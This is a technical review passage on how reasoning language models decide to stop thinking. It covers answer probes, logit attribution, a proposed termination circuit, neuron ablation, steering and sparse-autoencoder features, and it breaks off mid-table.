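A model may not have settled on an answer when it first writes it down. In the pie-chart example, a label based on first appearance would miss any later switch to 106. This seems to have mattered little on average in Nagle and colleagues' tests, where accuracy stayed flat after the first appearance. But the probe's training target is an event in the text, so its success is weak evidence that it detects an internal commitment. It may mainly detect that the model has just written down a result.

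### Is the probe reading the next word?

The activations just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to produce that word, so a probe that seems to detect a settled answer may be detecting only what the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this by training two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate answer the model would name and the other to predict its final answer.

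Han and colleagues used a synthetic task called DecisionDepth, in which the model has to choose among several candidates. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had their thinking mode off and wrote their reasoning as ordinary text. The probes read the activation immediately before the first mention of a wrong candidate, or distractor, in traces where the model had not yet named its final answer. The next word therefore always differed from the final answer.

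For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the coming distractor 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%). The second identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Chance is higher for the distractor because the distractor cannot be the correct candidate. After subtracting chance from each score, the gap between the two probes was about 70 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 57.5 points.

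The probe could decode the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. A study that took its activations from just before the conclusion would have found that its probe predicted the answer well, but the probe would have been detecting the next word.

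To check that the second probe could find an answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. The probe would probably have detected a natural signal of that strength and form, but it could have missed one that was weaker or that the model encodes differently.

Han and colleagues got the opposite result in their next experiment, which tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with thinking enabled. Their attention probe could use the whole trace so far. Across 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat it by only 23.0. Even before the trace mentioned any option by letter, the final-answer probe beat that baseline by 40.2 points. Copying the last letter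 mentioned would have achieved only 17.5 points, so the probe was not just repeating recent text.

The size of that difference is hard to interpret. The final answer is an easier target because it stays the same throughout a trace, while the next mention keeps changing. The experiments also differ in the task, the positions, the probe design and the use of thinking mode. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU again favoured the final answer, so the choice of model is a less likely explanation for the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to separate these influences by running both models on both tasks. On DecisionDepth, however, the new probes for the next mention did not train properly, so their failure is not evidence that the information is missing. The cause of the reversal remains unknown.

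The Qwen3-8B results are more relevant to reasoning models, and they make it unlikely that early answer probes detect only the next word. But the DecisionDepth results show that a probe can score highly even if it detects only the next word. Training a second probe for the next mention would check for this with little extra work, and it would be worth doing for the probes of Scalena and colleagues and Nagle and colleagues.

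Han and colleagues had less success establishing causes. They first steered the activations towards a different candidate at the point where the model writes its answer. If the method worked, this should have changed the answer, but it changed none of 400, so they drew no conclusion from this test.

They then replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. This made the model name the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. That is unsurprising, since the copied activation contained what the model needed to write the other name. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, which hints that naming a candidate and choosing it are separate. However, the experiment was exploratory, and they did not set in advance how small a change would count as no change.

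*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) had more success with steering. It identified a direction in the model's activations that predicted the answer before any reasoning. Steering along this direction changed the answer far more often than steering equally strongly in unrelated directions. When steered toward a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it, and sometimes gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. An early answer can therefore influence later reasoning, at least on some tasks.

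### Settled, correct and ready to stop

Some probes predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it will change. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split reasoning traces at each point where the model changed approach, had another model judge the intermediate answer in each part, and trained a probe to predict that judgement from the activation at the end of the part. Across six models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 on the kind of problems it was trained on, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. The probe's confidence was usually within about 10 percentage points of its actual success rate.

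The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar problems. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. On AIME it ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its confidence was off by an average of 28 points. An operator who chose a threshold on easier mathematics could therefore stop the model at many wrong answers on AIME. Part of the probe's success may come from detecting easy problems, on which most answers are correct.

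Zhang and colleagues could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished it. A tenth of the way through the paragraphs leading to an answer, their probe's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains some of its probes to predict what share of the possible continuations from a given point would reach a correct answer. This target suits early positions better, and a trace can score highly on it while its current trial answer is still wrong.

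In much of the existing data, settled answers and correct ones are hard to tell apart. Using problems of intermediate difficulty, Brown and colleagues labelled 40,000 positions by whether the trial answer had settled, judged against the model's own final answer. Judging against the correct answer instead changed fewer than 2% of the labels, so a probe trained on either set would score well on the other. The model's mistakes are more informative. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the model's chosen option 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, which shows that it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

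The difference matters most when a model settles on a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues treat this as a good place to stop, because the rest of the recorded reasoning did not correct the error. A rule based on a correctness probe would keep the model thinking in case it corrects the error. Either policy can be sensible, depending on how much time and compute extra thinking takes and how likely it is to help.

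Models don't reliably stop when they reach either kind of answer. Brown and colleagues found that in 88% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH500, the model settled on a correct answer before the end of the trace. In half of these traces, it had done so by about 21% of the way through and could have stopped there. Zhang and colleagues cut token use by up to 24% without losing accuracy by ending the thinking when their probe was confident that an answer was correct. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use that information efficiently.

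Models can learn to use this information better. After Brown and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B, it used 40% fewer tokens on MATH500, and its accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point.

These studies don't establish whether settling on an answer helps cause a model to stop on its own. The steering in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* changed which answer the model gave, and the other studies used probes to trigger forced stops, so neither shows what raises the stop token's logit when a model stops by itself.

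## Which parts of the network produce the stop token?

When a model stops on its own, the stop token's logit is usually higher than all the others. Attribution, ablation and activation patching can help identify which parts of the network raised it.

### Dividing a logit among the layers

Direct logit attribution works because the residual stream is a running sum. Following Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, the residual stream after the last layer is

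h = e + Σ aₗ + Σ mₗ,

where e is the list of numbers with which the current token enters the network, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention heads and the MLP in layer l add to it. To get the stop token's logit, the network multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight for that token and adds up the products. If u is the list of weights, the logit splits into the same parts as h:

stop logit = u·h = u·e + Σ u·aₗ + Σ u·mₗ.

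Suppose u is (2, −1, 0) and one MLP adds (3, 1, 5) to the residual stream. Its direct contribution is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 5. The last number the MLP added is the largest, but it has no direct effect on this token because its weight in u is zero.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the logit lens, which applies the same weights to the partial sum after each layer. This shows how the logit builds up through the network, while direct attribution isolates what one part added.

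The formula leaves out the rescaling that the network applies to h before computing the logits. The scale depends on the overall size of h, and therefore on every part. Zeng and colleagues ignore this step, and *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats it as approximately linear. Removing one part changes the scale for all the others, so the attribution only roughly predicts the effect of an ablation.

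A large share of the stop token's logit can also be irrelevant to stopping, because the stop token has to beat its rivals. In this invented example, the only serious rival is "Wait":

| Part of the network | Added to the stop logit | Added to the "Wait" logit | Added to the stop margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Late attention heads | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Late MLP A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
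| Late MLP B | 4 | −1 | +5 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | +3 |

MLP A supplies 40% of the stop logit, but it raises the logit for "Wait" by the same amount, so the stop token would still lead by 3 points without it. MLP B supplies only 20% of the stop logit, but "Wait" would lead by 2 points if it were removed. To explain a stop, researchers therefore need to measure how much each component contributes to the stop token's lead over "Wait", as well as to the stop logit.

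### A proposed termination circuit

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong applied direct logit attribution to Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, at the points where it stopped thinking. The MLP in layer 27 supplied about 40% of the stop token's logit. The eight largest contributors, most of them MLPs near the end of the network, together supplied 71%, while attention heads contributed very little directly. The post calls these MLPs and the layers that feed them a "termination circuit".

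These are shares of the stop token's logit, so some of that 40% may have raised other tokens' logits equally. Layer 27 is the last layer if the numbering starts at zero, as it does in other work on this model. The last layers write to the residual stream just before the network computes its logits, so they may contribute heavily to many tokens. Repeating the calculation for "Wait" or a comma would show how much of the pattern is specific to stopping.

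The post also tracked the stop margin through each trace. The margin stayed far below zero even after the model had enough information to answer, then jumped in a single step when the model wrote its final answer sentence. This led to an experiment that inserted that sentence, such as "So the final answer is 723", in the middle of the trace. An answer counts as settled here once trial answers are correct and stay correct.

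| Inserted sentence | Traces in which the stop token became the top choice |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after it had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before it had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that gave no answer | 0% |

The same sentence with a different number made the model stop in only 8% of traces, so the wording alone was rarely enough. Even after the model had settled on an answer, the margin stayed negative until the model stated it. The post concludes that the circuit checks whether the stated answer matches the one the model has computed. On this account, models overthink because nothing makes them state an answer as soon as they have it.

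This is much better evidence about natural stops than a probe can provide, because the experiment changed one condition at a time and measured the stop token itself. But the match could be with text the model has written instead of a result it has computed internally. By the time the answer has settled, 723 may already appear in the trace, and the network could be comparing the two numbers in the text. Repeating the test on traces that have not yet mentioned 723 would distinguish these explanations.

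A wrong number may also prevent a stop by making "Wait" more likely, since a wrong number calls for correction. The stop token's own logit could then be just as high as before. Reporting the two logits separately would show whether the wrong number lowers the logit of the stop token or raises that of "Wait". The test also does not show whether the model would stop in the same way after settling on a wrong answer and stating it, because the inserted answers were correct.

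### Removing and copying the circuit

Removing the four most important MLPs at sentence boundaries left the model unable to stop, although its reasoning remained coherent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, barely changed.

Some of this effect is expected because the experiment removed the parts that added most to the stop token's logit, so the logit should fall regardless of what those parts compute. Removing four other late MLPs would be a useful comparison. The method of removal also matters, because setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. For this reason, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces activations with ones from other prompts.

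The post also reports that copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence boundary made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. But a state copied from late in the network already contains most of what the model needs to produce the stop token, just as the states that Han and colleagues copied contained what the model needed to name a candidate. The result shows that the copied state is enough to make the model stop, but not that it contains the outcome of a check on the answer.

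If there is such a check, attention heads must play a larger part in it than their direct contributions suggest, because comparing a number in the current sentence with a calculation 500 tokens earlier requires attention. The heads could make this comparison in the middle layers, and the late MLPs could then raise the stop token's logit.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examined a model trained for a single task and found that disabling as few as three attention heads stopped it from verifying its work. Those heads mainly attended to previous tokens, while MLP weights encoded words such as "success" and "incorrect". A similar search in Qwen3-1.7B could look for heads whose removal makes the model stop as readily after a wrong number as after the right one.

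The forum post says that the same mechanism appears at about the same relative depth in Qwen3-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small. Those are further tests by the same author. No paper, public code or independent replication of the inserted-answer test appears to be available, and the post does not say how many traces its percentages are based on. It also gives two figures for when the answer is known, "about halfway" through the trace in its summary and a median of around 30% in the main text, without explaining the difference. (The logit lens also began as a LessWrong post, so the venue alone is a poor reason to dismiss the work.)

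### Neurons that become active near a stop

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each has an activation, which is a single number, and adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream in proportion to it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons that indicate when a model is about to stop. They scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the stop token:

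score = log p(stop token | r + v) − log p(stop token | r),

where v is what the neuron adds and r is the residual stream just before the MLP adds anything. A neuron that raises the probability from 1% to 2% has a score of ln 2, or about 0.69. NEAT takes this scoring method from earlier work, which reads the probabilities directly from the residual stream at that layer. Like direct logit attribution, it omits any effect that a neuron has through later layers.

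Liu and colleagues applied the score to 20 traces on mathematics problems and kept the 300 highest-scoring neurons in each. To enter the final set, a neuron had to appear among these candidates in at least 60% of the traces. It also had to be active mainly towards the end, which they measured by its centre of mass:

centre of mass = Σ t·cₜ / (T·Σ |cₜ|),

where cₜ is the neuron's activation at step t and T is the length of the trace. A neuron that is equally active throughout a long trace has a centre of mass of about 0.5. One that is active only during the last fifth has a value of 0.9. The threshold was 0.6.

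This filter is fairly loose. A neuron whose activation rises linearly from the first token to the last has a centre of mass of about 0.67, so a neuron that only tracked the number of tokens so far could pass it. The score also requires the neuron to favour the stop token at the end of the trace, but a neuron that tracks length could do that too.

While the model is thinking, NEAT compares the selected neurons' current activations with their average at real stopping points. It measures how similar the two patterns are, using cosine similarity, and checks that the current activations are at least a fifth as strong. The software then takes one of three actions:

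| Similarity to the pattern at a stop | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Insert the stop token |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | Block words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "But" |
| 0.4 or lower | Let the model continue |

In one example, the model had to find the angle between two lines. When it calculated that the product of their directions was zero, the similarity was 0.48 and NEAT began to block expressions of doubt. The model checked its work and concluded that the angle was 90 degrees. The similarity reached 0.68, and NEAT ended the thinking after 1,358 tokens. Without NEAT, the model reached the same answer after 2,198 tokens.

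Across three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, NEAT reduced average token use by 22–28%, depending on the model. In the four larger models (7 to 14 billion parameters), average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +0.5 percentage points. Because NEAT needs no trial answers, running time also fell, by about 21–23% in tests on AIME 2024.

Much of the saving probably came from blocking words of doubt. On MATH500, the full method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response by 829 tokens. Blocking words alone saved 685 tokens, and forcing stops alone saved 511. The overall saving therefore doesn't directly measure how well the neurons identify a place to stop.

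Liu and colleagues compared NEAT's neurons with two other sets. Accuracy was 92.2% with NEAT, 88.8% with the most active neurons, and 77.8% with the same number of random neurons from the same layers. But the random neurons also ended the traces much earlier, after 1,562 tokens on average instead of 2,914. A threshold that suits one set of neurons may be far too permissive for another. Tuning the threshold for each set so that they all save the same number of tokens would make the comparison fairer.

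Liu and colleagues say that they select neurons by their "causal contribution" to predicting the stop token, but their evidence shows only that the neurons' activity accompanies natural stops and would raise the stop token's probability if later layers had no effect. They never switched these neurons off at a natural stop to see whether the model continued. Their software ended traces early, but they never activated the neurons in the middle of a trace to see whether that would make the model stop.

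### Switching neurons off for one prediction

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, tested the effect of switching neurons off. They searched the last eight MLPs of two Qwen3 models for neurons that kept the model thinking after it had given a correct answer, which they identified by checking whether removing a neuron raised the stop margin. They excluded neurons whose removal made it harder for the model to write the answer itself. This left 256 target neurons in Qwen3-8B and 128 in Qwen3-1.7B.

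Switching off the target neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the stop margin by 12.9 points more than switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, where Qi and Jiang repeated the search from scratch, the difference was 17.0 points. This result comes from only 15 examples, but its 95% interval, 14.1 to 19.9, is far from zero.

This is the closest independent check on the termination circuit, because it used the same model and the same part of the network. It confirms that late MLPs have a strong causal effect on the stop margin, but in the opposite direction. Removing four whole MLPs prevented the model from stopping, whereas removing selected neurons from the last eight made stopping more likely. The late layers must therefore contain some neurons that make stopping more likely and others that make it less likely, and an attribution score for a whole MLP adds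 their effects together.

Qi and Jiang's results also suggest that the model does not always stop when it states an answer it has already computed. In their final mathematics test of Qwen3-1.7B, at least 54 of 256 traces reached a point where the model had stated a correct answer but still scored another token above the stop token. These problems were harder than the GSM8K questions behind most of the forum post's results, and the answers may not have been worded as final conclusions.

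#### The probe as a stopping rule

Qi and Jiang used the neurons to build a stopping rule. Once the model has stated an answer, the software computes the stop margin normally, then with the target neurons switched off, and then with each of two random sets switched off. If the normal margin is h, the margin without the target neurons is hₜ, and the margins without the random sets are h₁ and h₂, the rule computes

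c = hₜ − max(h₁, h₂)

d = max(|h₁ − h|, |h₂ − h|).

A high c means that the target neurons specifically were suppressing the stop token. A high d means that the model is sensitive to any disturbance at this point, so the test is unreliable. For mathematics, the software accepts the answer and ends the thinking if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75.

Suppose the normal margin is −8. It is −1 without the target neurons, −7.8 without one random set, and −8.3 without the other. Then c is 6.8 and d is 0.3, so the software ends the thinking even though the stop token was not the top choice in any of the four calculations. If the test fails, the software discards the altered calculations and the model continues normally.

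The rule reduced token use by 2.60%, after accounting for the overhead of the tests, on 512 traces from 256 MATH problems. The model was a version of Qwen3-8B with about 30% of its parameters removed. The rule ended 86 traces while the normal margin was still negative, and all 86 answers were correct. It changed none of the 428 traces that would have ended correctly, and it prevented six errors. A simpler rule that stopped only when the normal margin had reached zero saved essentially no tokens.

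The saving is small partly because the rule acts only after the model states an answer and requires a large effect. Looser early versions made mistakes. One accepted a single solution when the problem required all of them, so Qi and Jiang added a check on the form of the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the first version saved 18% of the tokens but made one correct answer wrong. After they tightened the limit on d, the rule saved 8.5% on new problems and made no correct answers wrong.

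#### Why permanent edits failed

Qi and Jiang tried several permanent changes to the model, but none reliably shortened its responses, which should have been possible if these neurons only prolonged thinking unnecessarily. One edit to the set of parameters kept in the pruned model lengthened responses by 170 tokens on average. Another shortened them by 173 tokens per problem in a first test but by only 18 in a larger one, where it did no better than a random edit. This second edit shortened traces that were already long and lengthened ordinary ones.

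The same neuron may prolong pointless repetition after the answer and help with a necessary calculation before it. Qi and Jiang looked for neurons with separate roles by comparing places where the model was repeating itself, checking, revising or trying an alternative. The neurons affected the stop margin in all four situations, but the differences between situations did not replicate in a second run. The experiment identifies neurons that affect stopping at certain points, but it does not show what they compute.

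The effect of switching off the neurons also doesn't show whether the answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, a more cautious version of the rule saved 1.1% of the tokens. It accepted 190 answers, of which 71 were wrong, although most of those would have stayed wrong if the model had continued. The effect predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.502, which is no better than guessing. Qi and Jiang therefore interpret a large effect as a sign that the model's decision is stable, not that it is correct.

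### Does the urge to stop build up gradually?

The forum post describes a sudden jump in the stop margin, while in Li and colleagues' work on SyncThink, the stop token's rank climbs steadily to first place as the model writes its conclusion. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) supports a sudden jump, but in a different kind of model, which reasons in continuous vectors instead of words. This model stops thinking when its current vector is similar enough to the stop token's. In preliminary checks, the similarity typically stayed below 0.2 during the reasoning and rose sharply near the final answer.

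Rank and margin can give different impressions of the same trace. Most of the vocabulary consists of tokens with no realistic chance of coming next, so the stop token can overtake 900 of them with only a modest rise in its logit. Its rank then improves greatly, while its margin changes much less. An invented example shows how far apart they can be:

| Point in the trace | Stop token's logit | Highest other logit | Stop token's rank | Stop margin |
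|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a calculation | 8 | 25 | 1,000th | −17 |
| After a check | 12 | 25 | 100th | −13 |
| Start of the conclusion | 15 | 25 | 10th | −10 |
| Just before the answer | 17 | 25 | 3rd | −8 |
| After the answer sentence | 26 | 24 | 1st | +2 |

The rank improves in fairly even steps on a logarithmic scale, but more than half of the margin's total rise comes in the last step. Whether the improvement looks steady or sudden therefore depends on which measure is plotted.

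Differences in time scale add to the confusion. Li and colleagues followed the rank from token to token through a concluding passage, while the forum post compared sentence boundaries. A rise spread over the 20 tokens of an answer sentence looks gradual when measured at each token but sudden when measured only at sentence boundaries. Averaging over many traces would also make jumps look more gradual, as it can with answers that settle suddenly.

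These explanations make the two findings compatible, but the studies used different models and tasks, so some of the disagreement could be real. Plotting both measures for the same traces, aligned at the end of the answer sentence, would settle this. For now, the most plausible account is that the stop token slowly becomes one of the leading candidates, then rises sharply when the model states its answer. If so, a rule based on rank can detect that a conclusion is approaching, but detecting that the model is about to stop also requires the margin.

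### Why can steering shorten thinking without triggering a stop?

Steering with a single direction, such as Sheng and colleagues' pre-allocated vector, can shorten or lengthen the average trace. But in the forum post's experiments, no direction made Qwen3-1.7B stop at an ordinary sentence boundary mid-reasoning. The best direction achieved only about 20% of the effect of copying the full internal state from a real stopping point. The post concludes that the trigger is a complex pattern with no simple way to control it.

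Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, seem at first to contradict this. In each of 457 correctly answered traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found the point after which the model consistently gave the first token of the correct answer at least 90% probability. They then subtracted the average activation before this point from the average after it. Both averages came from the same trace, so the problem and its difficulty could not explain the difference, but the later position in the trace could.

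Adding the resulting direction at layer 18 shortened the thinking, with a correlation of −0.82 between steering strength and length. A moderate setting made traces 31% shorter, but accuracy dropped from 72% to about 56%. In a related test at layer 6, strong steering made the model finish almost immediately, and steering the opposite way kept it from finishing. Steering with the same strength along a control direction, which other researchers had linked to a model's confidence, had almost no effect on length.

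So there is a simple way to control length, at least in this model. But Jayabahu and Adeleke applied it at every token, and the question in the forum post was whether a push could cause a stop at one chosen boundary. Some arithmetic shows that these are very different demands.

Suppose the stop margin is −15 at an ordinary sentence boundary and copying the full state raises it to 2, an increase of 17 points. A direction with 20% of that effect adds 3.4 points. With one serious rival, the chances of stopping are:

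| Position | Margin without steering | Chance of a stop | Margin with steering | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence boundary | −15 | 0.00003% | −11.6 | 0.001% |
| Just after a stated answer | −2 | 12% | 1.4 | 80% |

At the ordinary boundary, steering makes the model about 30 times as likely to stop, but it still almost never does. After a stated answer, the same steering usually ends the thinking. If the model kept restating its answer with these odds, it would stop after an average of 1.2 statements with steering, compared with 8.4 without. Steering would shorten the average trace considerably, but the operator could not choose exactly where the thinking ends. This agrees with the forum post's observation that steering could make the model stop when it was already close to stopping, for example just after it had stated an answer.

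#### The push has to last

Steering can also shorten a trace by changing what the model writes so that it reaches its conclusion sooner. Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence of this in pruned models, which can often detect a good stopping point but fail to reach one. They let a pruned model continue the same partial trace many times, then compared activations from the continuations that stopped with activations from those that ran to the token limit. They used the difference as a steering direction, adding it at one layer for every token.

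Steering raised the share of traces that ended by themselves in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and did not lower it in the other two. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 60% of its parameters removed, the share rose from 51% to 66% on the harder MATH500 problems, so about a third of the traces still did not end by themselves. Steering also changed the reasoning before the stop. In a 7-billion-parameter model pruned to the same degree, paragraphs that began with a word such as "wait" or "hmm" fell from 12.3 to 5.8 per thousand tokens.

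Jayabahu and Adeleke's attempt to make the effect permanent supports the same conclusion. They trained the first part of the network to reproduce the steered activations without steering, but only after the point in each trace where the model, if forced to answer, was already correct. When the training target kept the steering on from that point to the end of the thinking, traces on the 24 training problems became 11% shorter. When the steering rose to the same strength and then faded, they became only 1% shorter. If brief steering at the right moment could trigger a stop, the fading version should have worked much better.

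With a stronger, sustained push, the trained model used 20–24% fewer thinking tokens on five sets of new problems, and its accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 percentage points. Training towards a random direction of the same strength made the traces slightly longer. The reduction was larger on problems where the original model had kept thinking for longer after it could answer (correlation 0.70, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.85). A constant push can therefore shorten some traces more than others, presumably because it has more effect where the model is already close to stopping.

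These results don't rule out a single-direction trigger. The forum post tested only the directions its author could construct in Qwen3-1.7B, and Jayabahu and Adeleke studied only one other model. A direct test would be to add Jayabahu and Adeleke's halt vector at a single sentence boundary and measure the stop margin there. Qi and Jiang's experiment suggests that changing many neurons at once can move the margin by more than ten points at a chosen position, but they selected those neurons for their effect after a correct answer and used software to end the thinking.

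Inserting a sentence that states the answer remains the most precise way to provoke a natural stop, and it works through the text instead of the activations. The operator has to know which answer the model has reached. Forcing a trial answer can reveal this, but an operator who has the answer has little reason to make the model produce the stop token itself.

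## Can the causes of a stop be named in terms people understand?

In Qwen3-1.7B, a few late MLPs, chiefly the one in layer 27, raise the stop token's logit. A doctor who asks why a model stopped considering a patient's symptoms needs to know whether it had compared its diagnosis with the alternatives or had only written a sentence that sounds like a conclusion. Layer 27's role is consistent with either explanation, because the layer number identifies a place in the network but not what the network computes there.

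Single neurons are often no better, since many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore try to replace layers and neurons with named features.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained theirs on the last layer of two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. An activation x in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of 65,536 features, keeps the 50 largest and sets the rest to zero:

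z = TopK(W(x − b) + c),

where W, b and c are learned numbers. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength. Training makes the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², as small as possible. With only 50 features available for each token, training favours directions that recur across many texts, and people can often recognise what those texts share.

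Researchers find features first and then name them, usually by reading the passages in which each feature is most active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also interprets features from the parameters alone. Multiplying a feature's direction by the network's output weights shows which tokens the feature makes more likely, so one calculation could list the features that most directly make the stop token more likely.

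A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on whether a model stops. In an invented example, two features reconstruct the activation (3.1, 1.9, 0.4) as (3, 2, 0). The error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.4), about 1% of the activation by squared length. If the stop token's weights are (1, 0, 10), the features contribute 3 to its logit and the error contributes 4.1. An explanation based only on the features would leave out more than half of the logit.

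### Features that raise or lower "wait"

A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained one with 32,768 features on layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on the same layer of its base model. The crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths from both models' activations, then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder. If a feature's direction is long in the reasoning model's decoder but near zero in the base model's, the feature probably arose during training for reasoning.

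Troitskii and colleagues looked for the features that affect "wait", the word that often keeps reasoning going. Switching off every feature in turn would take more than 32,000 runs per example, so they estimated each effect from a gradient:

effect of feature i ≈ zᵢ(fᵢ · g),

where g describes how the probability of "wait" changes with the activation. They averaged the results over 620 traces cut just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 features that raised its probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

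The features that raised the logit of "wait" were mostly active on "wait" itself and on "But". The features that lowered it were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of a stretch of reasoning, and another on final answers at the end of mathematical traces. Features that lower the logit of "wait" could help end a trace, because they raise the stop margin whenever "wait" is the highest-scoring alternative to the stop token. However, the study did not measure the stop token's logit.

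Troitskii and colleagues then steered with each of the 100 features on a single prompt, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Amplifying the features that make "wait" less likely considerably delayed the word's next appearance, while amplifying those that make it more likely often produced only strings of "wait wait wait". Four features gave more interesting patterns: returning to the initial approach, repeating "I don't know", recalling unrelated facts, and switching between concluding and trying again. When steered in one direction with the last of these features, the model wrote that it had found the only solution and ended its trace, but in the other direction it wrote a question about whether there was another possibility.

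That example is the most direct link so far between a nameable feature and a stop, but a larger test did not support it. Troitskii and colleagues amplified the same four features during the first 100 tokens of responses to 100 MATH500 problems. Median response length rose by 21–45%, even though three of the four features lower the chance of "wait". Accuracy stayed within three points of the 81% baseline for three features and fell to 61% for the other. The added vector was 1.5 times as long as the activation, and there was no comparison with a random vector of the same length. The extra tokens may therefore reflect the size of the disturbance more than the meaning of the features.

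### Tracing "Wait" back through the network

An attribution graph also shows what activates a feature. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first replace each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. They then run the model on one prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at their values for that prompt. The rest of the network is then additive, so a single number can express how much one feature contributes to a later feature or to a logit. After removing the weak links, people group and name the remaining features.

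Freezing attention makes the graph readable, but the graph cannot show why the model drew on one earlier position rather than another. This would be a serious gap if stopping depends on the model comparing its stated answer with a calculation hundreds of tokens earlier.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for "Wait" in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their transcoders model only how reasoning training changed the MLPs, and the base model's MLPs run alongside them. The rebuilt model's top next token differed from the distilled model's at 9–14% of positions, compared with 28.5% when the base MLPs ran alone. Even a small average error could matter here, because failing to choose the stop token once can add thousands of tokens.

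In one example, the model had correctly found the answer to an AIME problem, 70, after about 1,100 tokens, but its most likely next token was "Wait". The features that contributed most to this prediction promote words of hesitation. Those features depended mainly on the tokens in the text and on features active on the prompt's formatting. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and no feature in the graph appeared to check the answer or express uncertainty.

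Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning training taught the model to hesitate by reflex. If the same is true of Qwen3-1.7B, it weakens one explanation for the result in the forum post on the termination circuit, namely that a wrong stated number prevents a stop by making "Wait" more likely. But the graphs cover only changes to the MLPs, so they would miss any checking done by the base MLPs or the attention heads.

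To test the graph, Hu and colleagues collected all 4,812 features that promote hesitation and 811 that are active on prompt formatting, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy was unchanged on three benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Adding both groups to a model with base MLPs restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the length, while adding either group alone did little. Changing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

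This is much stronger evidence than the MATH500 steering that nameable features affect how long a model thinks. But it explains why the model continues, not why it stops, and thousands of features that each promote a word such as "hmm" are very different from the reason a doctor would want.

### Steering strategies and suppressing features

Fang and colleagues (January 2026) used features to control what a model does while it thinks. They chose five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method and testing a hypothesis. For each strategy, they listed typical words and kept the features whose ten most promoted tokens included at least two of those words. This left a few dozen features, which they tried on 50 past AIME responses to find the most effective one.

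They then steered with that feature for 512 tokens, and three language models judged whether the new text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. The success rates, averaged over five strategies and two models, were:

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
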